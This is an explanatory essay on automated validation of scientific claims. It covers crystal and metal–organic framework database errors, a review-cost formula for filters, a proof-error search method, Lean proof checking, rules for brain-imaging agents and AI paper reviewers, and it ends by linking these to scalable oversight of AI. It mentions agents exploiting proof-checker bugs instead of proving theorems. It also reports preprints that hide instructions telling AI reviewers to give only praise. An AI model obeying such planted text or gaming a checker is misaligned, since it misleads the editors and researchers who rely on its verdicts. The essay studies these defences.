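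The Microsoft team had reported that the sample was disordered and released the data that made this reanalysis possible. Juelsholt did not contact the team before publishing. He found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the team had already identified as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals. The case is good evidence that the novelty check can miss known compounds, but one compound doesn't show how many others it misses.

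### Metal–organic frameworks

Metal–organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Chemists use computer simulations to search thousands of them for ones that could store hydrogen or capture carbon dioxide. The simulations need "computation-ready" structures, with no solvent left in the pores, no disorder and every hydrogen atom in place. Converting an experimental CIF into this form can introduce errors.

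MOSAEC, a program by White and colleagues, looks for errors in structure files by calculating each metal's oxidation state, roughly the number of electrons it has given up. *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) describes an yttrium compound whose file lacked the hydrogens on two water molecules. That left two bare oxygens, each of which takes two electrons from the metal, whereas water takes none, so yttrium's apparent state rose from +3 to an impossible +7. In another file, software had removed positively charged molecules from the pores along with the solvent, so zinc appeared to be +3 instead of +2.

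MOSAEC was 96% accurate on 14,796 manually checked structures. White's team ran it on more than 1.9 million structures in 14 databases and found error rates above 40% in most of them. Of the top candidates from eight earlier screening studies, 52% were chemically invalid. Searching for extreme performance may select for errors, since a missing atom can leave extra room in a pore or a charge that attracts gas.

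The 96% accuracy figure comes from experimental structures, and MOSAEC may be less accurate on hypothetical ones. Other methods also give lower error rates. *LitMOF* (2025), which uses language models to compare files with the original papers, classed 72.6% of 128,699 experimental frameworks as correct. An earlier program flagged about 25% of one widely used collection. These methods examined different databases and looked for different faults, so their error rates can't be ranked, but all are too high for anyone to use the files unchecked.

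Neural networks can learn to recognise the errors. Gibaldi and colleagues trained one on over 11,000 structures that people had inspected and labelled as having missing hydrogens, unbalanced charges or disorder. Its scores, between 0.925 and 0.949 depending on the error, are the probability that it ranks a structure with the error as more suspicious than one without it, not the share of structures it classifies correctly. The best versions of the network use oxidation states from MOSAEC as input, so they can miss the same errors as MOSAEC, and agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

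Another network, MOFClassifier, was trained on structures that had passed earlier checks and on a larger unlabelled group. It reclassified 12.1% of the unlabelled structures as probably sound, including Cu-BTC, a framework that chemists have made many times. The rule-based programs had rejected Cu-BTC because its metal atoms have an unusual open side.

An undetected error in an experimental structure can spread to thousands of new files, because developers cut these structures into building blocks and reassemble the blocks into hypothetical frameworks. Those files then become training data for models that predict properties or generate more frameworks. Chung and Lah warn that this creates a feedback loop, though it is hard to say how much of the error comes from faulty blocks and how much from the assembly software. One hypothetical library that didn't use blocks from the main experimental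 collection still had an error rate of 40%.

Faulty structures have already reached training data. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (2025) reports its own check of the frameworks used to train a set of machine-learning models for carbon capture. No structure had overlapping atoms, so all of them would have passed a distance cutoff. But 16.7% had a carbon with too few bonds, and 22.6% contained a stray molecule.

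Some errors are much easier to repair than others. LitMOF corrected about 93% of the structures with hydrogen errors but only 34% of those with disorder, where the original measurement may not determine which arrangement is right. CoRE MOF, a large collection of experimental frameworks, no longer forces every structure into a complete model. Its 2025 release marks 17,202 structures as ready for computation and 23,635 as not ready.

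## How much expert review a filter saves

No chemist could examine millions of generated crystals by hand, and reviewers of ordinary research papers are starting to have the same problem. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, almost one for each submission. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports that nearly 26,000 papers received at least two human reviews each, or over 50,000 reviews in total.

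arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, decided to limit what people could send. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the second batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains. Since 1 October 2026, an author may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and use up the moderators' time, so good papers can wait for days or weeks. The cap didn't reduce the total in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counts a record 42,152 submissions in October.

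In medicine, much of the growth comes from papers based on quick analyses of public health datasets. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, describe a sharp rise in such papers over three years, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. The publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in 2025 because they were simple queries of public data, according to 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*. Over 3,000 of them used a single American health survey.

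Frontiers' *research integrity* page reports that its staff block around 45% of manuscripts before peer review. That figure measures how much reading the filter saves, but not how many good papers it rejects or how many bad ones it lets through.

### The review-cost formula

Three quantities determine how much a filter helps:

- The base rate, p, is the share of submitted claims that are valid before any check.
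- The catch rate, c, is the share of invalid claims that the filter rejects.
- The false rejection rate, f, is the share of valid claims that the filter rejects.

A journal's acceptance rate is a poor estimate of p because publishers also reject sound papers for editorial reasons. Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* page lists over 3.1 million submissions and 539,000 published articles for 2025, a ratio of about 17%.

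Suppose N claims arrive. Of these, pN are valid, and the filter passes pN(1 − f) of them. The other (1 − p)N are invalid, and the filter passes (1 − p)N(1 − c). Experts review everything that passes, so dividing the total by the number of valid claims gives the reviews needed for each valid claim found:

reviews per valid claim = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

The 1 in the formula represents the review of the valid claim, and the rest is time spent reviewing invalid claims that passed the filter. The formula comes from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

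With no filter, c and f are both zero, and the formula reduces to 1/p. Some AI reviewers would hardly improve on that. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 conference papers, and four of the models accepted nearly all of them. A much better filter might catch 90% of invalid claims and wrongly reject 5% of valid ones.

| Base rate | Filter | Reviews per valid claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 100 |
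| 1% | c = 90%, f = 5% | About 11 |
| 0.1% | c = 90%, f = 5% | About 106 |

The last row shows what happens when weak claims become easy to produce. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive and 100 are valid. Without a filter, experts must review all 10,000. The filter passes 95 valid claims and 990 invalid ones, which cuts the work to 1,085 reviews. If another 90,000 invalid claims then arrive, the filter passes the same 95 valid claims but a total of 9,990 invalid ones. The experts now have 10,085 reviews to do, slightly more than the 10,000 they had before the filter was built.

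To return to 11 reviews per valid claim, the filter would have to catch 99% of invalid claims. Each tenfold increase in invalid claims requires a filter that lets through a tenth as large a share of them, so the next increase would require a catch rate of 99.9%.

The alternative is to keep the base rate from falling. arXiv's cap makes it harder for one author to submit dozens of weak papers. Frontiers now requires authors of some public-data studies to add new experiments or data from their own institutions, so a weak paper takes more work to submit. Both measures also burden people doing good work. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

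The formula treats all reviews as equally long, but the invalid claims that survive a filter are probably harder to judge than the ones it removed. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" while the underlying argument is lacking. An editor can no longer quickly dismiss a weak paper for reading badly.

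### Why the false rejection rate needs a limit

The formula can make a bad filter look excellent. When 1% of claims are valid, a filter that rejects 99.5% of the invalid ones can reduce the work to about two expert reviews per valid claim found, even though it also rejects half of the valid claims. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a filter that rejects everything is right 99% of the time.

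A filter does more harm by rejecting a valid claim than by passing an invalid one. The rejected claim may never get a second look, whereas the invalid one wastes a single review, in which the reviewer will probably notice the problem. (A false alarm from checkCIF does less harm, since the author can usually answer it in writing.) Nie and colleagues therefore fix a maximum false rejection rate, such as 5%, and look for the filter with the highest catch rate within that limit, an approach they call one-sided verification. The idea goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who designed hypothesis tests the same way in 1933.

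The plausibility rules that Song and colleagues developed for crystals show how much the choice of limit matters. Their looser contact rule rejected 0.8% of sound structures (f) and caught 28.9% of artificially damaged ones (c). All eight rules together rejected 18.2% and caught 91.1%. If one candidate in a hundred were sound and real errors were as easy to catch as the benchmark's artificial damage, experts would review 72 candidates for each sound structure they found using the single rule, and about 12 using the full set. Someone with plenty of reviewers might still prefer the single rule because it rejects far fewer sound structures.

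When most submissions are valid, a filter saves little expert review by this measure. If 95% of the structures sent to a journal were right, experts who read all of them would do about 1.05 reviews for each valid one. The filter would still help keep errors out of the archive, which is a separate benefit. The formula matters most in searches where nearly every candidate fails.

### Separating the search for errors from their confirmation

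Nie and colleagues at Stanford wanted to raise the catch rate without rejecting more valid work. They tested their method on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The AI models that judged the proofs had no reference answers or proof-checking software.

The simplest approach is to ask a model whether a whole proof is correct. A more robust version, called voting, is to ask 16 times and reject the proof if enough answers are negative. Adding votes stops helping fairly soon. Going from 16 votes to 64 changed the catch rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and left it at 35.6% on another. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of the model's typical answer but don't make that answer more accurate.

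The Stanford program, OSVerify, relies on a difference in difficulty. Finding the mistake in a long proof is hard, while deciding whether one particular step is wrong is often easier. The program works as follows:

1. It splits the proof in two and then splits each half again. With the complete proof included, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. A model searches each piece for possible errors, with the full proof in view. It can afford to be suspicious at this stage, because it only proposes errors.
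3. A validator, which is normally the same model with different instructions, examines one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof or is only minor. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "invalidates the proof" votes that any single error received. The program rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

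Suppose the search proposes three errors, which receive 3, 15 and 1 of the 16 votes. The proof's score is the highest of these, 15/16, so with a threshold of 14/16 the program rejects it. Averaging the three would give a much lower score, even though one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof.

The team used three sets of solutions. Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems. The table gives catch rates for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with the false rejection rate capped at 5%.

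| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Separating the two jobs also helped a second model, gpt-5-mini. Its catch rate was 82.9% on Putnam100, about 25 percentage points higher than with voting, and 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval, about 17 points higher.

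Putting the gpt-oss-120b results into the formula makes the research-level gains look more modest. With a base rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of exactly 5%, experts would do 68 reviews per valid FirstProof-Eval solution after voting, 45 after OSVerify and 40 after OSVerify with training. For Putnam100, the figures are 65, 32 and 12. Even with the best of these filters, a mathematician sorting through research-level proofs would save a lot of time but still read about 39 invalid proofs for every valid one.

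Extra computing doesn't explain the improvement. When each method used about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per Putnam100 solution, voting caught 41.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify caught 86.2% and the trained version caught 94.8%.

### What training added

To train the validator, the team collected 1,687 proposed errors, each labelled by whether it justified rejecting the proof. Every error proposed in a valid proof counted as a false alarm. For invalid proofs, an untrained copy of the model with access to a reference answer judged each error five times, and the team kept the errors it rated serious at least three times. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the validator whenever its verdict matched the label.

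Training helped most when the team allowed no false rejections. On Putnam100 the catch rate then rose from zero to 85.8%, while on FirstProof-Eval the gain was much smaller, from 50.4% to 57.8%. The Putnam100 rate started at zero because the threshold has to be above the score of every valid proof. If all 16 votes go against even one valid proof, no threshold is high enough and the filter has to pass everything. Training reduced such unanimous mistakes.

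Some of the Putnam100 gain may come from the validator recognising the style of official solutions rather than from better mathematics. All the valid solutions in that set are official ones, AI models wrote all the invalid ones, and the validator's training data included other problems from the same competition. Training did not improve the validator's results on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions. Nie and colleagues instead attribute this to the validator already confirming nearly every serious error that the search had found. The small gain on FirstProof-Eval, which the team kept out of training, is probably the better guide to how the validator would perform on new material.

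### Errors in eleven preprints

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with much stronger models on 11 preprints from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. In a draft on the Manin constant, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years, OSVerify found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

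All 11 preprints had errors in their proofs, but their main conclusions survived revision. A filter that rejected all 11 would have been wrong every time if a valid paper is one whose main conclusion holds, and right every time if it is one whose proof is correct as written. Anyone who measures a base rate or an error rate therefore has to define validity first. For papers like these, a list of confirmed mistakes is far more useful to an author or referee than a verdict of pass or reject.

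### From test problems to real submissions

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the paper contains the whole argument. Whether a paper about a new material is correct depends on what was in the powder, and searching the text would not have shown whether the A-Lab's tin and antimony atoms were ordered.

The team also deliberately used weak models in the benchmark tests, to imitate problems too hard for a model to solve reliably. This is a sensible approach, but a strong model reading a proof at the limit of its ability may fail in different ways from a weak model reading a competition proof, so the catch rates may not apply in that case.

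For the main results, the team chose the threshold using the test problems themselves, whose answers were known, so the catch rates are the best that any threshold could have achieved. Someone screening real submissions wouldn't have those answers. There were also few valid solutions. FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5% limit allowed one false rejection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

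Nie and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They took 100 valid Putnam solutions that shared no problems with the test set and chose a threshold that rejected at most one of them. A filter with a true rejection rate of 5% on valid solutions would have only about a 4% chance of rejecting so few. On the test set, OSVerify then caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting caught none, because its threshold had to be so high that no solution could reach it.

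That is encouraging, but the 100 solutions came from the same competition as the test. If a field set its threshold using old, well-understood results, its filter could still reject new ones that look different.

### Auditing a filter with random samples

Experts can estimate a filter's error rates on real submissions by re-examining a random sample of the claims it passed and another of the claims it rejected. They shouldn't know which sample a claim came from, because knowing the filter had rejected it would make them more suspicious.

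Take an invented filter that receives 10,000 claims, passes 1,000 and rejects 9,000.

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Random sample | 200 | 300 |
| Valid claims in the sample | 20 | 1 |
| Estimated valid claims in total | 100 | 30 |
| Estimated invalid claims in total | 900 | 8,970 |

Scaling up each sample gives about 130 valid claims out of 10,000, a base rate of 1.3%. The filter rejects an estimated 8,970 of the 9,870 invalid claims, a catch rate of 91%. It also rejects about 30 of the 130 valid claims, a false rejection rate of 23%.

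This filter loses almost a quarter of the valid claims, even though the rejected sample contains only one mistake in 300. It rejects so many claims that even a tiny share of them can be large compared with the few valid ones. Looking only at the rejected sample would therefore make the filter seem much better than it is.

The sample also leaves the false rejection rate highly uncertain. One valid claim in 300 is consistent with about 1 to 166 valid claims among the 9,000. If the estimate for the passed claims is right, the false rejection rate could be between 1% and 62%. The catch rate is much more certain because invalid claims are plentiful. Sampling error in the passed group changes it by only about half a percentage point.

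A larger sample would help, but it would take much more expert review. To be 95% confident that the filter loses no more than 5% of valid claims, the experts would have to examine about 3,500 of the rejected claims and find no valid ones. That is over three times as many as the filter passed to them.

A field can estimate the false rejection rate with less expert review by sampling more heavily among claims that the filter only just rejected, where mistakes are more likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can also send known valid claims through the filter without marking them, as Nie and colleagues in effect did with their 100 solutions. A hundred planted claims would give a better estimate than 300 random rejections, provided they resemble the real valid submissions. That condition can be hard to meet for new discoveries, so some random sampling is still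 worthwhile as a check on the planted claims.

The audit also depends on the experts being right. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they found that five of the 42 solutions that specialists had labelled valid were invalid. With the old labels, a filter that correctly rejected all five would have appeared to have a false rejection rate of at least 12%. It makes sense to have a second expert check any claim on which the first expert and the filter disagree, and a few on which they agree.

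An audit of a filter's error rates will soon be out of date if the submissions keep changing. The Next Web reports a study in which one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This tenfold rise suggests that error rates measured in 2023 would be a poor guide to a filter's performance now.

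## Proof checkers, analysis gates and AI reviewers in other fields

Every filter described so far makes mistakes, and experts can only estimate how often by sampling. Mathematics has a much stronger check. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and a false step can't get through unless the program has a bug. Few other fields have anything like this. Some have programs similar to checkCIF, which apply fixed rules to one kind of data. Many also use language models that read a paper and give an opinion, which is the weakest kind of check but works on almost any subject.

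### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). This makes most formal proofs far too long for a person to check, so a computer checks them.

Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats "whole number" as a type and 7 as an object of it. A small program called the kernel works out the type of the finished object and checks that it matches the statement. Suppose a proof uses the theorem "if P, then Q" and supplies a proof of P to conclude Q. If the supplied proof establishes P only for positive numbers, the kernel rejects the step. The kernel checks only the finished object, so it treats proofs written by people and by AI the same way.

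The kernel therefore has to be right. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious bugs in the kernel for years, until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, because those checkers probably don't share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

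Formal proofs used to take a lot of human work. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work to formalize. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

### Extra assumptions and wrong statements

A proof can compile in Lean and still mislead people, because it may rely on an extra assumption or prove the wrong statement.

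Extra assumptions in a Lean proof are easy to find, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes and a reader can compare the list with the three axioms that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, normally uses. An author can add an assumption by declaring a new axiom or by writing a placeholder where a proof is missing, so that the rest of the file still compiles. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of AI-written proofs that rejected 19 of 44 because they relied on this placeholder.

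No program can fully settle whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a definition, but nobody will be able to prove it, so people tend to notice this kind of mistake. Accidentally making a statement too easy is more dangerous, because someone may then prove it. In one project on kinetic theory, a statement was trivially true because it referred to a class of functions that turned out to contain only the zero function. Lean accepted it, but a human reviewer noticed the problem.

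Even careful experts make mistakes when translating theorems into a proof checker's language. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 recent papers, without the proofs, into Lean by hand over ten months. After people had reviewed every statement in depth, AI models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases the translation was faithful but the published theorem was false as written, usually for a trivial reason. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ is 1 because log 1 is 0. The paper should have required ℓ to be at least 2.

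Sometimes the mismatch between a paper and its Lean code is much larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the blog Xena, 290 results came with code, and the Lean files for about 38 papers don't state the main theorem at all. The paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, comes with Lean code that proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with a checked proof could easily assume it did.

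### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could have read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

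1. The statement is right. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. The export contains no code that could run, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with the checkers.

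*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the individual checks. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

A few checks didn't finish at first and, like checkCIF alerts, needed an explanation. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of con-leche did. Five of the 175,187 modules exceeded another checker's step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

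The part that people had to understand was very short:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is not 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition on n excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians already knew the zeta function is zero. The condition on 1 is there because the function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

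The statement is also more trustworthy because it is older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's proof. Their project also used the same body of theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, a known result, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

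### Proofs written in prose

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, where one wrong symbol can go unnoticed. A day after releasing its 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, which would have allowed Lean's kernel to reject the faulty step.

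Checking prose is much less certain, as a human audit of an earlier OpenAI release shows. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a prose chapter and a Lean proof. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, gathered 18 assessments of the chapters. Three chapters had one assessment each, six had two and one had three. Some reviewers worked through constants and individual lemmas, while others looked mainly at the argument's structure or its use of earlier literature.

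The audit distinguishes a confirmed error from an unjustified step, a missing explanation that a reader could fill in, and a step that nobody has checked closely enough to judge. The reviewers found no confirmed error that affected a main result. Chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of convex bodies, was the least certain. One reviewer asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to verify, while another asked only for minor revisions.

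One of the audit's objections also had to be withdrawn. In Chapter 6, on quantum information, a reviewer objected that a condition on the probability of success should have been on the probability of failure. The printed formula was correct. It had a bar over one symbol to indicate failure, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar.

These findings are encouraging but don't give an error rate. The 18 documents didn't come from 18 independent reviewers, the two organizers contributed some of the assessments, and nobody planted known errors to see how many the reviewers would catch. Later research is better evidence for some chapters. For example, another mathematician proved a stronger version of the result in Chapter 7. If that proof is right, the original conclusion follows.

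Even if the doubts about Chapter 8 are justified and its prose has a gap, the Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right. An expert checking whether OpenAI's ten results were true would therefore have done better to start with the formal statements. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured these at 0.26% of the Lean code. They are still demanding to read, because OpenAI wrote 218 definitions of its own instead of using Mathlib's wherever possible. The release's records list the work as reviewed by AI agents.

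Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can certify that a formal statement matches an informal question, because a program can only compare formal objects. Someone would first have to translate the question into formal language, and that translation would need checking too. The argument is convincing about the limits of proof, but it doesn't show that only people can judge a match. In Browning's project, AI models found 11 errors that expert reviewers had missed, although people then confirmed each one.

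Their main example is a dispute over Chapter 4, which disproves a conjecture about infinite groups. A critic objected that the groups OpenAI constructed lack a property the conjecture requires. The argument was still going on four weeks later, which Kallel and El Louadi blame on a shortage of experts. But they also report that the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. In that case, Lean's kernel has checked a proof that suitable groups exist, and the objection can be right only if a definition is wrong or the kernel has a bug. The dispute may have lasted partly because people were arguing about a question Lean had settled.

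### Rules for brain-imaging analyses

Most scientific claims can't be proved from axioms, but programs can still enforce some rules about how researchers reach them. Brain-imaging researchers can analyse a scan in many defensible ways. When seventy teams analysed the same dataset, no two did it the same way, and their conclusions differed substantially. AI agents can now run such analyses quickly, but they can also pick an unsuitable method or stop too early.

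*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform that sets rules for these agents. Before an analysis starts, the researcher can record the question, the permitted methods and what would count as success or failure. The platform seals this record with a code that would reveal any later change. Programs check the plan and the results, and return BLOCK for a serious violation or WARN for a questionable choice.

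| Problem | Finding | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| No record of how the data are divided for training and testing | BLOCK | The researcher supplies one before the analysis runs |
| The agent used the test data when choosing which measurements to include | BLOCK | The agent corrects the analysis |
| The agent removed the average signal of the whole brain, a disputed step | WARN | The agent runs the analysis both ways or adds a caveat |
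| The software version is missing | WARN | Someone completes the record |

Each claim then gets one of six labels: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. A qualified claim holds under some permitted methods but not others. A rejected claim has no consistent group of methods that supports it. A blocked claim has failed a check required for confirmation.

In one study, researchers compared brain scans from 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without. They expected the two groups to differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. The platform ran 24 relevant combinations of methods, and half supported the hypothesis. More usefully, it showed that the result depended on how connections were measured. Two measures always supported the hypothesis, and two others never did. The platform labelled the claim as qualified, whereas a single analysis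 could have produced either a clear success or a clear failure.

The first version of this result was wrong. After a server fault, a general-purpose AI agent took over the scoring and counted every statistically significant difference as support, even those in the wrong direction, which made support for the hypothesis seem almost universal. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and looking at the results. The team has since added a check that the direction matches the hypothesis. Crystallographers similarly improved their checks by turning past mistakes into new tests.

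The platform's rules held back weak claims in two other studies. One tested 70 possible links between brain connections and behaviour in cocaine users. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the platform didn't let the search count as confirmation. The other compared studies from different cultures, but the platform blocked its conclusion because each group contained only six to eight entries, below the recommended minimum of 17.

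The numerical results are strongest for choosing tools, which happens before any claim is made. Across seven AI models and 60 tasks, the first choice of tool was right 23.3% of the time without the platform and 93.6% with it. A co-author helped choose the correct answers, which may have favoured the platform's vocabulary. On a separate set of 50 questions, the share of claims backed by evidence that a reader could find rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. Most claims still failed, usually because the cited source was real but off topic.

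There is much less evidence about how well the platform judges claims. Chen and colleagues tested it on 60 prepared cases, of which 16 were invalid, five were valid and 39 were meant to produce warnings. It accepted none of the invalid cases and blocked none of the valid ones. With only five valid cases, though, the actual rate of false rejections could be as high as about 45%. The team also assembled the cases after finding the scoring error, so the test doesn't measure how often the platform misses kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

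Materials scientists can base a similar check on physics instead of rules of good practice, as the Prague team did when it ran energy calculations on published crystal structures. If the atoms move a long way when a program lets them relax, the structure is suspect. The check can expose mistakes for which nobody has written a rule. But 143 of the 632 most serious warnings that the team inspected were false, mostly because of gaps in the model's training, so an expert still had to judge each one.

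### Language models as reviewers

A language model can comment on any paper without a formal statement or a set of rules, but for a long time its comments were of little use. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to cause a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched known ones. A reader would have had to go through about 15 unmatched reports for each match, although some of those may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

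*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) tested models as critics of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts had marked where each flawed solution went wrong. The models' performance varied widely, and on some tasks human experts outperformed the best model. This variation is useful for research on scalable oversight, because a model that is weak on one set of problems can stand in for an overseer who knows less than the system being judged.

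Those scores are out of date. The models that found 11 mistakes in Browning's statements were checking research mathematics that experts had already reviewed. The error-search method of October 2026 found real mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined.

AI reviewers seem to do best on narrow questions. In the Brain Researcher tests, three models judged whether a cited source supported a claim. People re-examined 272 of the results and agreed with 96% of the verdicts, and none of the disagreements switched a claim between supported and unsupported. Comparing a theorem with its Lean translation is harder. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a two-stage review missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed, even though the theorems came from textbooks. The human reviewers made mistakes too, and a majority of them approved at least three translations that Lean later showed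 to be wrong.

These results come from authors who weren't trying to deceive the reviewer. But authors control the text an AI reviewer reads and can put instructions in it. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only praise, some in white text. Some models, like the ones in Verma's test that accepted almost every paper, are lenient even without such instructions. Hidden instructions don't work on a Lean kernel, because nothing written in a proof can make it skip a step.

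AI reviewers also raise convincing false objections. The missing bar in Chapter 6 would mislead any model given the same extracted text, because the model would be reasoning correctly about a formula that isn't in the paper.

### What each check costs, and what it leaves to people

| | Lean proof | Rules for one kind of data | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass certifies | The formal statement follows from the listed axioms | The analysis broke none of the rules | Only that this reviewer found no serious error |
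| Cost to build | Very high, but shared by a whole field | High, and each field needs its own | Low |
| What people still judge | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters | Whether the rules cover the likely mistakes, and what the results mean | Whether each objection is right, and whether the reviewer missed anything |

Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, written by more than 700 people since 2017. Brain Researcher needed machine-readable descriptions of about 2,000 tools and a database linking brain regions, tasks, datasets and publications. By contrast, the instructions for Browning's AI audit fit in one paragraph. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much work Brain Researcher takes to use.

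Even in mathematics, the strongest check isn't available for every claim. Browning and colleagues looked at all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics* published between 2020 and mid-2026. They judged that for 30 of them, just stating the main theorem in Lean would require a major research project, because Lean doesn't yet have the necessary definitions.

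## The argument from crystallography to the oversight of AI research

The case for copying crystallography's validation pipeline in AI research has five steps:

1. The pipeline let a few experts oversee far more structures than they could have checked by hand.
2. It worked because claims were machine-readable, authors deposited raw data, physical law and a large reference database limited the possible answers, and the checkers were independent of the authors.
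3. AI research has these features or can acquire them.
4. The checks still work when the producer is more capable than the checker, or when developers train the producer on the checker's verdicts.
5. Validation pipelines are therefore a good model for scalable oversight.

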